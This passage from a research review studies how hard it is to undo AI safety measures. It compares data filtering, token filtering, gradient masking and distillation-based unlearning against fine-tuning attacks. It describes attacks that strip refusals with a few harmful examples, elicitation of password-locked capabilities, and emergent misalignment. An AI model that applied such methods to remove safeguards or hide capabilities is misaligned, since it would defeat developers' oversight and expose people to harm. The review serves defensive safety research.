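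The $200,000 is a rough guide to an attacker's costs, since it also paid for exam questions and for material on other subjects, such as computer security. The biology papers came from a public archive, so the work was in choosing them. A developer that has filtered its own training text doesn't have that expense, because the filter has already picked out the documents needed to undo the filtering.

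### Filtering single tokens

Deleting whole documents from the training data loses a lot of harmless text and still misses sensitive passages in documents about something else. Models can learn from even brief passages, as OpenAI's GPT-2 did when it picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in English web pages. Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and tried to remove knowledge of medicine while keeping knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject.

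Rathi and Radford labeled the tokens with an existing tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, each with a short description. About 600 of the features were related to medicine. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, or if it was next to a medical token and activated at least one. The second rule makes the labels cover whole phrases such as "insert the catheter". Running this tool over all the training text would have taken too much compute, so they used its labels to train a small classifier that labeled the rest.

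The experiments used two kinds of token filtering. In loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens but doesn't learn to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it. In models with 521 million parameters, token filtering reduced medical knowledge as much as document filtering did, but reduced knowledge of biology less.

Rathi and Radford measured the effect of filtering as a slowdown:

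slowdown = C / C₀(L)

The slowdown is C/C₀(L), where C is the computing used to pretrain the filtered model, L is its prediction error on medical text, and C₀(L) is the computing an unfiltered model needs to reach the same error. For the largest model, token removal gave a slowdown of more than 7,000, meaning that the model predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Document filtering gave a slowdown of about 30. The slowdown grew with model size under both methods.

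After token removal, the largest model scored close to chance on two medical exams and gave far fewer correct answers to open questions about health. One answer described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". Its scores in subjects outside biology and medicine hardly changed.

Rathi and Radford measured restoration separately from the slowdown, by fine-tuning the filtered models on medical papers until they predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model. They compared these models with one that had learned medicine and then gone through RMU, an unlearning method. At 1.8 billion weights, restoring the model filtered by token removal took about 13 times as many tokens as restoring the unlearned model. The ratio was 3 for loss masking and 1.5 for document filtering.

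The difference between 7,000 and 13 arises partly because the filtered model is already fluent and knows a fair amount of biology, whereas an unfiltered model trained with so little compute is bad at everything. The filtered model also learns from entirely medical text, while most pretraining text is about other subjects. It can therefore make up its medical deficit much faster than the slowdown might suggest.

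The 1.5 figure is harder to reconcile with *Deep Ignorance*, which also filtered whole documents and found a more than tenfold advantage over safeguards added later. The experiments differ in subject, model size and filter, and predicting medical prose is probably an easier test of recovery than answering exam questions. Glarou and Jaggi used the same test as Rathi and Radford and found a modest benefit from filtering tokens rather than whole documents. In a model with about a billion weights, recovery took 230,000 tokens after token filtering, a little over twice as many as after document filtering.

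Restoration also took a smaller share of the original pretraining compute as the models grew. The share fell faster for the unlearned models than for the filtered ones, so the relative advantage of filtering increased with model size. Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether larger models will therefore need more extensive filtering.

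When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of their classifier's labels, a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective, even in small models. A stricter threshold compensated for a poor classifier but removed more harmless text. They expect that a developer could train the removed material back into a filtered model fairly efficiently, though they think this would still be expensive for an outside attacker.

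### Keeping a subject in weights that can be deleted

Another approach, selective gradient masking, is less sensitive to labelling mistakes. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a model on text about the unwanted subject but confined what it learned about that subject to a small set of weights, which they then deleted.

The team trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia, reserving a small part of each layer for biology, the subject to be removed. On articles labelled as biology, training adjusted only the reserved weights. On some articles labelled as something else, the team turned the reserved weights off, so the rest of the model had to learn to work without them. Training on the remaining articles adjusted all the weights. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

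The advantage is that what the model learns from unlabelled text on the subject also tends to end up in the reserved weights, because the model already handles the subject there. Shilov and colleagues tested this by training smaller models on children's stories in English and Spanish, then deleting the weights reserved for Spanish. In one run they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from about a million tokens. The share of unlabelled Spanish that leaked into the rest of the model shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

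To test restoration, the team fine-tuned the Wikipedia models on an equal mix of biology and other articles until they predicted biology as well as an unrestricted model. The RMU model needed 13 million tokens of biology. The gradient-masked model needed 92 million, the same as a model whose training text had excluded biology, medicine, chemistry and earth science. A model whose training text had excluded only biology needed 85 million. Both of the larger amounts are more than half of all the biology in the full training text, which was about 137 million tokens.

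Restoring a capability can be as hard in a model that processed text about the subject throughout pretraining as in one that never received any. The difficulty depends on what the final weights contain. However, the model trained with gradient masking needed about 5 percent more compute to reach the same general performance.

### Two models with the same outputs

In all these comparisons, the filtered and unlearned models already behaved somewhat differently before fine-tuning. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) removed that difference by using distillation, which trains one model to reproduce the probabilities that another assigns to each possible next token.

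Researchers trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs, on Korean text as well as English, until the two models' outputs were almost identical. They also trained a third model, from random weights, to copy the same outputs. All three models behaved alike, and none could handle Korean.

When the team fine-tuned all three models on Korean, the formerly bilingual model relearned it much faster than the other two learned it. The new model learned it about as slowly as the English-only model it had copied. The result was the same at every learning rate they tried and in a second experiment where the missing skill was multiplication and division. This is the strongest evidence in these studies that behaviour can't be used to predict how much training restoration will take, because even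 perfect imitation of a model that had never learned the subject did not remove the knowledge.

Distillation may turn suppressed knowledge into absent knowledge. Lee and colleagues applied ordinary unlearning to a model and then distilled it into a new one. The new model picked up the wanted abilities but little of the hidden ones, and in some cases it resisted relearning almost as well as a model trained on filtered text. Distillation worked less well when the unlearning had been poor. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU had damaged the skills the model was supposed to keep, and the model distilled from the result was easier to restore than the others.

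Training a new model from random weights costs about as much as pretraining again, so the team also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. The damaged weights are

θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN

where θ stands for the unlearned model's weights, N is a set of random weights, β sets the size of the noise, and α sets how much of the old model gives way to it. At α = 0 nothing changes, and at α = 1 nothing of the old model is left. Larger values of α made the repaired model harder to restore but also took more computing to repair. At the strongest setting, the method matched filtering while using 60 to 80 percent of the computing needed to retrain from scratch.

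The results were less clear for Google's Gemma 2, an existing model with two billion weights. The method slowed the return of WMDP knowledge, but the model lost almost five points on MMLU, and other unlearning methods had a similar tradeoff. Lee and colleagues blame the short repair stage, which used only 0.015 percent as much text as Gemma's pretraining. Removing knowledge thoroughly after pretraining seems to require a substantial fraction of the compute used for pretraining.

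### A filter that fine-tuning fully reversed

Unlike O'Brien and colleagues, Maiwald and colleagues continued their own attack until the models had recovered, but their models read protein sequences instead of text. These models learn to predict amino acids hidden from them, and the largest had three billion weights. The team removed viral proteins from the training data, which made the models worse at predicting such proteins but barely changed their performance on others.

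Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored models of every size to the level of an unfiltered one within 1.4 billion tokens. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 GPU-hours and cost $47 to $79. When trained further on a related task, the restored model performed almost exactly like an unfiltered one. The sequences are mostly public, so access to data is hardly the bottleneck here that O'Brien and colleagues hope it will be for language models.

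Larger protein models learned more from each step, but filtering had left them further behind, so they needed more tokens to recover. They also needed a larger share of their pretraining tokens, whereas Rathi and Radford found that this share fell as models grew. The two results may be compatible, because Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount of pretraining data, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more. The number of tokens needed to recover can therefore rise with model size in both experiments and still fall as a share of pretraining in Rathi and Radford's.

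The table sets the restoration results side by side for the largest model in each experiment.

| Experiment | Weights | What counted as recovery | Tokens needed after filtering | Compared with a safeguard added later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Predicting biology articles | 85–92 million | About 7 times as many |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | Predicting medical papers | 0.1–0.23 million | No direct comparison |
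| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Predicting medical papers | Reported relative to unlearning | 1.5–13 times as many |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Predicting viral proteins | Up to 1.4 billion | No comparison |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Exam questions | More than 305 million | More than 10 times as many |

In every comparison, missing knowledge took more training to restore than suppressed knowledge. The size of the difference varies widely, and the number of tokens needed varies far more. Both depend on the subject, the filter and the test, so none of these figures is a general estimate of the training needed to restore knowledge.

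All of these models are also far smaller than leading systems. Filtering seems to open a wider gap as models grow, and Maiwald and colleagues note that Roland and colleagues (2026) found the same in language models of up to five billion weights. But a wider gap at the end of pretraining doesn't necessarily take more training to close, and the two studies that tracked this training as a share of pretraining found opposite trends.

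The subjects were also broad. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges that filtering works better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrower behaviours, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works poorly on dispositions.

### When a document supplies the knowledge

A filtered model can still use knowledge supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had another model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, each hard for a layperson to answer alone but easy with the abstract. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract, because they had kept their general ability to read and reason.

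Circuit breaking had failed quickly under fine-tuning, but models with this safeguard had trouble using the sensitive biology even when the answer was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model gave some protection against both kinds of attack. However, no combination withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and also supplied the abstract.

This weakness matters less if a search engine can find the document. The person asking could then have read it without the model, so O'Brien and colleagues argue that the model adds little danger. The weakness can also be useful to a developer, who could filter a subject out of a model and, without retraining it, give trusted users a version connected to a library of the removed material.

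## Why the costs differ

Ten examples were enough to make GPT-3.5 Turbo answer most harmful requests, while training on 305 million tokens did not teach another model the biology that had been filtered out of its original training data. There are three main explanations for this gap. One is that an attacker has to add much more information to teach a model a missing subject than to stop it refusing. Another is that a model trained to answer some harmful requests will also answer others, whereas it mostly has to learn facts one at a time. The third is that pretraining uses far more text than safety training, so a model tends to revert to what it learned first. All three fit the results so far, but they have different implications for whether a developer could make a value hard to remove.

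### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues turned a pretrained model into a good chatbot with only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. They proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which style and format to use with people. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis, and it would explain why safety training is so easy to undo.

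Their evidence came mainly from comparisons of chatbot replies, in which style counts for a lot. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, used tasks with answers they could check, such as school maths problems and questions that take several steps. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on up to 10,000 examples and found that accuracy kept rising, roughly as

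P ∝ D^(1/b)

where P is accuracy, D is the number of examples and b is a constant fitted to the results. Formatting stopped improving after about 100 examples, but mistakes in reasoning continued to fall.

A model trained on the original 1,000 chatbot examples solved 14.7 percent of the maths problems, while one trained on 1,000 maths examples solved 46.5 percent. Yet when GPT-4o compared the two models' replies to the same problems, it preferred the chatbot-trained model's replies 84.4 percent of the time. Some of the early support for the hypothesis may therefore have come from judges who mistook good style for ability.

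Lambert (2025), in Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, also calls the hypothesis wrong, because post-training can greatly improve a model's reasoning. But Lambert thinks most of the improvement comes from bringing out abilities the model learned in pretraining. One open project fine-tuned models on up to 14.3 million maths examples, and reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems has since produced much better results. That seems too few problems to teach mathematics from nothing. Lambert accepts that post-training can teach new skills, but considers this far less efficient than bringing out existing ones, and says it is hard to tell when a skill is new.

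Newer work has mostly kept this distinction and dropped the claim about style. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) found that a little supervised training taught a billion-parameter model the required answer format, and that reinforcement learning then improved its reasoning. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, argue that the important difference is between bringing out a capability and creating one, and that supervised training and reinforcement learning might each do either.

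The original hypothesis fits safety better than reasoning. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) changed only the last step of a pretrained model's calculation, which converts its internal state into probabilities for the next token. This cut the model's measured toxicity to zero but raised its accuracy on school maths only from about 4 to 14 percent. Post-training can teach a model a good deal, but much of what it teaches about safety seems simple.

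### The shortest program that does the job

Much of this dispute turns on vague words such as "knowledge" and "superficial". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a quantity measured in bits. They define a task T by its possible inputs, how often each occurs, and a rule for scoring the answers. The complexity of the task is the length of the shortest program P that reaches an average score of at least δ:

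C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

A program that solves school maths problems on its own would be very long, since it would need to handle both English and arithmetic. If it can call on a language model with weights θ, it might need little more than a prompt. C(T_δ | θ) is the length of the shortest program that has free use of the model, and the difference

I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

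is the amount of information the model holds about the task. On this definition, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that many tasks with a large C(T_δ) have a small C(T_δ | θ) once θ comes from a pretrained model.

This also answers Raghavendra and colleagues. A short program may be enough for a good score, while a slightly better score may take much more information. So performance could keep improving with more examples even if most of the ability was already there.

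Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, but the length of any working program is an upper limit. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built three kinds of program, which contained either a prompt, compressed training examples for fine-tuning the model, or a small set of extra weights. They counted the code and everything stored in it toward each program's length, but not the model or standard software libraries.

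Short programs did surprisingly well. The three pretrained models tested initially scored between 2.6 and 29.6 percent on school maths. A 545-byte program, about as long as a short paragraph, raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2 percent. A 151-kilobyte program raised it to 78.4 percent, and much longer programs hardly improved on that. For English-to-French translation, a 499-byte program raised Olmo 3 7B's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on a standard scale.

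Getting the best score out of a pretrained model sometimes took a far longer program. The smaller Olmo model needed about 0.6 megabytes for maths and 3.1 megabytes for following instructions. SmolLM3, a model with three billion weights, needed 6.2 gigabytes for maths. After post-training, both models scored higher, and programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes made little difference because post-training had already built in most of what the longer programs had supplied.

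The 6.2 gigabytes is probably a very loose upper limit. Three billion weights take about six gigabytes at two bytes each, so the best program the team found for SmolLM3 may have replaced the whole model. The post-training of both models also included practice material for the maths and instruction tests, which could explain part of the drop.

By this measure, C(T_δ | θ) should be small if a model knows a subject but refuses to discuss it, because the program only has to get past the refusal. If the model never learned the subject, the program has to supply it. The team didn't measure refusals, but the fine-tuning attacks described earlier give a rough upper limit on C(T_δ | θ) for them. Ten harmful examples, at a page each, come to about 30 kilobytes of text before compression.

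### One switch and ten thousand facts

A toy calculation with illustrative numbers shows how large the difference in information can be. Suppose a model can either answer a kind of question or decline it, and always declines. Switching it to answering takes log₂ 2 = 1 bit to specify the choice, plus a short instruction to apply it.

Suppose a second model lacks 10,000 unrelated facts, each with 1,000 equally likely answers. Specifying each fact takes log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits, and because the facts are unrelated, the total is about 100,000 bits. Restoring the second model therefore takes about 100,000 times as much information as restoring the first.

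But 100,000 bits is only 12.5 kilobytes, which a model could easily store. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found that small models could hold about two bits of knowledge per weight after seeing each fact 1,000 times. At that rate, the 10,000 facts would fill about 50,000 weights, a tiny part of a model with billions. So the amount of information can explain why one restoration needs more tokens than the other, but not why the larger one needs hundreds of millions.

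### Short programs that are hard to find

The length of a program doesn't measure the work needed to find it. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij et al., 2025) tested ways of bringing out the hidden capabilities of password-locked models. A password of eight random lower-case letters contains only 38 bits of information, but someone who has to guess it faces more than 200 billion possibilities.

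Short programs can also be hard to write. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a small model improved its answers by asking a stronger model yes-or-no questions. With at most ten one-bit replies, it closed 23 to 72 percent of the gap between the two models on easier tests and 7 to 38 percent on harder ones. The replies fit in two bytes, but getting them required a stronger model that could already do better on the problem.

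Program length also excludes the time the program takes to run, even though some of the programs that Vergara-Browne and colleagues built have to fine-tune the model before it can answer anything. In other cases, length overstates the effort an attacker needs. Ten thousand facts need a fairly long program, but an attacker can copy them in seconds if they are all in a public encyclopaedia.

For suppressed abilities, however, ordinary training seems to find a short program easily. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* trained only a few randomly chosen weights. Training between 10 and 100 weights recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and training a few thousand to a few tens of thousands recovered 95 percent. If training almost any small set of weights can produce an improvement, an attacker doesn't have to search for the right ones. The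 password-locked models that resisted fine-tuning, described earlier, are exceptions.

### How far one example carries

An example teaches a model more about other cases when they have more in common with it. Ten harmful examples changed how GPT-3.5 Turbo handled hundreds of other requests, but learning some invented birth dates barely helped a model guess the rest.

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) uses simple mathematical models to explain the two patterns. Suppose a model already has m rules for a task but has no information about which one to apply. Asked "What is 2 + 2?", it could reply "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem", each correct in some setting. One example can show which kind of reply to give, and the model can then apply that rule to every other sum. The example may be a single word, but it removes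 log₂ m bits of uncertainty about the rule.

If a task consists of n separate concepts, the model needs at least one example of each. When examples arrive at random, many repeat a concept that has already come up, and the expected number needed to cover all n is

n (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) ≈ n ln n

The 10,000 facts in the toy calculation take about 98,000 examples to learn, even if the model could learn each fact from a single example. Learning any one fact also barely changes the model's average score, because it helps with only one question in 10,000.

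To measure what a real model learns, Donoway and colleagues define its excess description length:

EDL = Σᵢ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n L_test

Here n is the number of training examples, and ℓ is the model's error, in bits, when it predicts the correct answer yᵢ to question xᵢ just before training on example i. L_test is its average error on new examples after training. The difference, EDL, measures the information the model has taken from the training data that also helps with new cases. If the answers are random, the model may memorise them, but the expected EDL is zero because what it memorises doesn't help with new cases.

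*Bits That Count* applies this measure to real models on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. Bringing out a capability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, and sometimes a single example was enough to reach a large share of a model's best performance. Controlled experiments linked the difference to whether the model already had relevant knowledge.

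Real models also have to see most facts many times. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) inserted new facts into the training of OLMo, an open model. Each time a fact appeared, the model immediately became more likely to state it correctly, then lost some of that gain as it trained on other text. It learned the fact only as these small gains built up. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), models with 360 million weights learned invented facts, with accuracy rising steeply over the first 300 exposures to a fact and levelling off at around 1,000. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that how often a fact occurs in the training text strongly predicts whether a model can recall it.

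These numbers explain the amount of training needed better than the size of the facts does. If each of the 10,000 facts takes a 20-token sentence and needs between 300 and 1,000 exposures, the model has to read between 60 and 200 million tokens. This is again only an illustration, since larger models learn more from each exposure, and an attacker who trains on nothing else gives the model less time to forget. Still, the total is close to the scale of the biology experiment by O'Brien and colleagues. Their attack trained the model on each paper only twice, so many facts may have come up too rarely for the model to learn them.

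A model that has learned individual facts about a subject may not have learned even the obvious conclusions that follow from them. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of earlier research, reports that pretraining on "A robin is a bird" did not make a model more likely to predict "Robins can fly", although models could draw that inference when the first sentence was in the prompt.

However, dispositions don't always generalise more easily than capabilities. A new skill could be quick to teach if it follows a single rule, while a disposition made up of many unrelated habits could take a separate example for each habit.

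### The pull of earlier training

Another explanation is based on how much training went into a behaviour. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that fine-tuned models tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining, a property the paper calls elasticity.

In one explanation, a language model is a way of compressing text. The better the model predicts a text, the fewer bits are needed to store that text using the model. A model of limited size can't capture every pattern in its training data, so it compresses best by capturing the most common ones. There is far more pretraining data than post-training data, so pretraining largely determines which patterns are most common.

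Now add a small third dataset that differs from both. Let D₁ be the pretraining data, D₂ the post-training data and D₃ the new data, and let γ₁ and γ₂ measure how poorly the model compresses the first two. Ji and colleagues derive

dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl)

where l is the size of D₃ divided by that of D₂, k is the size of D₁ divided by that of D₂, and Θ means that the two sides are equal up to a constant factor. If the pretraining data were a million times larger than the post-training data, the new data would damage the model's fit to the post-training data about a million times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

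The derivation assumes the model learns from all three datasets at once. In practice, a model learns from them in order, and the gradual forgetting of facts during pretraining suggests that recent text has more influence than its share of the total. Ji and colleagues also assume a particular statistical pattern in the data, and they name this assumption as the main theoretical limitation. The result is therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

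In one of two tests of this idea, researchers saved three versions of a model during fine-tuning, then trained later versions on text from earlier ones and earlier versions on text from later ones. Training later versions on earlier text gave a lower prediction error in all 27 comparisons, although the difference was sometimes tiny, as with 0.1719 against 0.1721. This is only indirect support, since text from the earlier versions might be easier to predict.

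In the other experiment, the researchers trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models with more of the initial training lost the behaviour it taught faster, but the decline slowed as they approached their pretrained state. Both the fast drop and the later slowdown became more marked as model size increased from half a billion to seven billion weights, and as pretraining increased from two to three trillion tokens.

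Ji and colleagues explain the faster loss by saying that heavily trained models had moved further from their starting point and so reverted more strongly. But this doesn't fit well with their own formula, in which a larger D₂ should make the training more resistant to change. If the experimental result is general, a developer couldn't protect a value just by adding more examples of it in post-training.

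Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a different account of the same rebound. They split the effect of further training into a driving force, which depends on the new data, and a rebound force, which depends on the model's current behaviour. In the simplest version of their theory, the rebound force at one point in a reply is

F = −a Σ pᵢ² + (1 − a) Σ qᵢ²

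where a is the probability that the reply will turn out acceptable, and pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities of each possible next token in acceptable and unacceptable replies. A negative F pushes the model towards unacceptable replies. The sum Σ pᵢ² is 1 if every acceptable reply continues in the same way, and 0.1 if ten continuations are equally likely. So the push is strongest against a model that nearly always refuses and always uses the same words.

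To test this, Huang and colleagues trained models on four sets of safe answers, ranging from one fixed template to answers in many styles. Among models that had reached the same level of safety, those trained on more uniform answers lost it faster during later training, even when that training used ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. Each comparison used the same pretrained model, so the amount of pretraining can't explain the difference. The result also fits Zhang and colleagues' earlier finding that fixed refusals are especially easy to overwrite.

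In a second experiment, Huang and colleagues taught models a behaviour, trained them out of it until their scores were back near the starting level, and then taught it again. The longer the first round of fine-tuning had lasted, the faster the behaviour came back. The models had all returned to about the same score before the second round, so the difference must come from some remaining trace of the first round, not from a pull towards pretraining.

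Their theory covers fine-tuning on limited data. They could not measure the two forces directly in models of this size, so the experiments show only that the models changed as the theory predicts. The experiments do show, however, that the variety of the training data matters as well as the amount.

### Cases that break the pattern

The explanations lead to the same conclusion about refusals but different conclusions about other cases. The table shows how hard it would be, under each explanation, to undo a safeguard or a value, or to supply missing knowledge.

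| Case | Information needed | Generalisation | Pull of earlier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general refusal from post-training | Easy | Easy | Easy |
| Thousands of unrelated missing facts | Hard | Hard | No clear prediction |
| A single missing fact | Easy | Easy | No clear prediction |
| A broad value with a large share of pretraining text behind it | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| A value that consists of many unrelated habits | Hard | Hard | Depends on the amount of data |

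Missing knowledge is easy to supply when there isn't much of it. The training text of Llama-3-8B ended in March 2023, so it could not show which artist had that year's most streamed song on Spotify, but one sentence in the prompt can supply that fact. In a study using a hundred such news events, Raghavendra and colleagues found that earlier training on multi-step questions helped a model learn and use new facts. *Novel-WD* (2024) added new facts by training a small number of extra weights and found diminishing returns beyond about ten facts. If a dangerous task depended on only one or two missing facts, leaving them out of the training text would give little protection.

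Some dispositions persist through post-training. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) followed two families of models through post-training on tasks that call for a random choice, such as picking a number. Post-training did not fully remove preferences the models had picked up in pretraining. Such a preference is simple to describe, and reversing it should take very little information, so the influence of earlier training best explains why it persisted. But ordinary post-training probably wasn't aimed at removing these preferences, and a developer who tried to remove them might have succeeded quickly.

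The traces Huang and colleagues found suggest another way a disposition could last. Their experiments included emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly much more widely. A few steps of training on good answers stopped most of the bad behaviour, and a few steps of bad training brought it back. A good value might leave a similar trace after a developer trained it out. The trace would make the value easier to restore later, but it would not stop the developer from using the model in the meantime.

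## The case that values cannot be made like missing knowledge

A developer can leave virology out of a model's training text and still have a useful assistant. Leaving out lying, bullying and the abuse of power would be much harder, because people write about them constantly and a model trained without that text would be bad at predicting what people do. This is the main reason to doubt that a value could ever be as hard to reverse as missing knowledge is to supply.

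1. A value selects among the actions that a model can represent. It does not determine which actions those are.
2. A useful model must be able to represent deception, coercion and abuse of power, in order to predict people and recognise wrongdoing.
3. So the actions that a good value rules out remain available to the model.
4. Reversing the value therefore means changing which available action the model chooses, and the developer has no missing knowledge to supply.
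5. Changing such a choice takes little training.

The claim that a value only selects among actions is nearly true by definition, since a disposition is a tendency among the things a model can do. A value might also affect which actions a model considers, though. Someone of good character may never think of robbing a neighbour, but would understand the idea if somebody else suggested it, and a developer who gives a model a wrongful order supplies the idea in the same way. Knowing what an action is also differs from being good at it. A model could know from novels what blackmail is and still plan it badly, but then its lack of skill provides the protection, whatever its values are.

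The inference that a reversal takes little training because it requires no new knowledge is less secure. Switching on a behaviour that a model already has seems to take little information, but a change that takes little information to specify can still be hard to find. Only experiments can show how much training a reversal takes. Most of the relevant ones have tested something slightly different, namely what happens to a disposition when developers remove the text that seems to produce it.

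### Models trained on cleaner text

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, suspected that a model that had read little toxic text would have only a muddled representation of toxicity. A network usually has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions that stand for different concepts overlap. They measured the overlap of concept i as

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, taken over all other concepts j

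where vᵢ is the direction for concept i, with length 1. The measure is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. In a toy network with four dimensions and twelve patterns to represent, the patterns that were rare in the training data overlapped most with others. Their overlap fell towards the average, about 0.8, as the team added more examples of them. If toxicity overlaps with unrelated concepts in the same way, suppressing it will damage those concepts too.

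The team then trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights. The training data always included the same filtered web text, and for most versions it also included posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum used as a source of almost purely toxic text. These posts made up 0 to 25 percent of the data. Models trained on more of them were better at detecting toxic text. They also generated more of it at first, but it was easier to suppress.

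The table compares the model trained only on clean text with the one trained on 10 percent 4chan posts. Steering means shifting the model's internal activity away from toxicity as it generates text. Toxigen and Real Toxicity Prompts are sets of prompts. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher means more toxic. The last column gives the prediction error on ordinary web text, which shows how much steering damages the model.

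| Training text | Steering | Toxigen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% toxic | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% toxic | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% toxic | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

With weak steering, the model that had read toxic text did better than the clean one on both Toxigen and Real Toxicity Prompts. Medium steering of that model did about as much damage as strong steering of the clean one. At those settings, the model that had read toxic text was far ahead on Toxigen but slightly behind on Real Toxicity Prompts. The team also trained its probes on Toxigen texts, so part of the advantage may be specific to that dataset.

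Ordinary post-training showed the same tendency. After DPO, the clean model had a Toxigen score of 38.9 and the other model had 27.5, though after supervised fine-tuning the gap was less than two points. Under strong steering, the clean model gave harmful answers to 46 percent of adversarial prompts, compared with 38.5 percent for the other model.

These results support the claim that a model needs some understanding of wrongdoing to avoid it well. They also show that this understanding is hard to remove, since filtering out toxic text left most of the concept of toxicity in place. Probes for toxicity were, on average, only about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained on the most 4chan text than in the clean model.

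Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, found a similar pattern with harmful requests. They scored web text for harmfulness, pretrained 1.7-billion-weight models on different selections of it, and then safety-trained them. After fine-tuning each model on school maths problems, they measured how often it complied with harmful requests. The model pretrained on unselected text complied 38.8 percent of the time, while a model pretrained only on the safest text complied more often, at 43.8 percent.

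Adding harmful text that another model had rewritten to explain its dangers lowered the figure to 33.6 percent. Adding dialogues in which an assistant refuses harmful requests lowered it to 25.1 percent, and articles on why such requests are wrong lowered it to 20 percent. The team also tried tagging unsafe passages during pretraining, so that the model could avoid text it would tag. This lowered the rate to about 8 percent, compared with about 30 percent when they introduced the tags only in fine-tuning.

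Maini and colleagues conclude that a model which has never seen unsafe patterns doesn't learn how to respond to them. A five-point difference is weak evidence for this, though it may be right. Keeping only the safest text also removes a lot of harmless information, as they point out, and this could have made the model worse in other ways. The larger improvements came from text that taught refusal and moral reasoning directly, so we can't tell from them what understanding wrongdoing contributes by itself.

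Neither team measured how hard a deliberate reversal would be. Li and colleagues didn't try to train the toxicity back in, and Maini and colleagues used harmless maths problems. Still, after the same fine-tuning, compliance ranged from about 8 percent to 43.8 percent depending on the pretraining text. All of these models could presumably represent the harmful answers, so whether an action remains available doesn't determine how easily a model goes back to it.

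### Knowledge and propensity

The finding that cleaner text can weaken a safeguard seems to conflict with the biology experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, in which filtering made models unusually hard to restore. They suggest that the two kinds of experiment removed different kinds of thing. They hypothesize that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the training documents, such as the details of a laboratory method, but fails for propensities that need no precise knowledge, such as toxicity, attempts to comply with harmful requests, and adherence to a set of principles. A model can't work out an obscure experimental result from general text, but it can form an insult from words that appear throughout its training data.

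To test this, they attacked two of the models that Maini and colleagues had trained, one on unfiltered text and one on text filtered to remove toxic and harmful material. One attack fine-tuned the models on 3,900 harmful requests with compliant answers, for 1,218 steps. Another put examples of compliance in the prompt. A language model then graded the answers to 250 new requests on whether the attacked model tried to comply and whether the answer would have worked.

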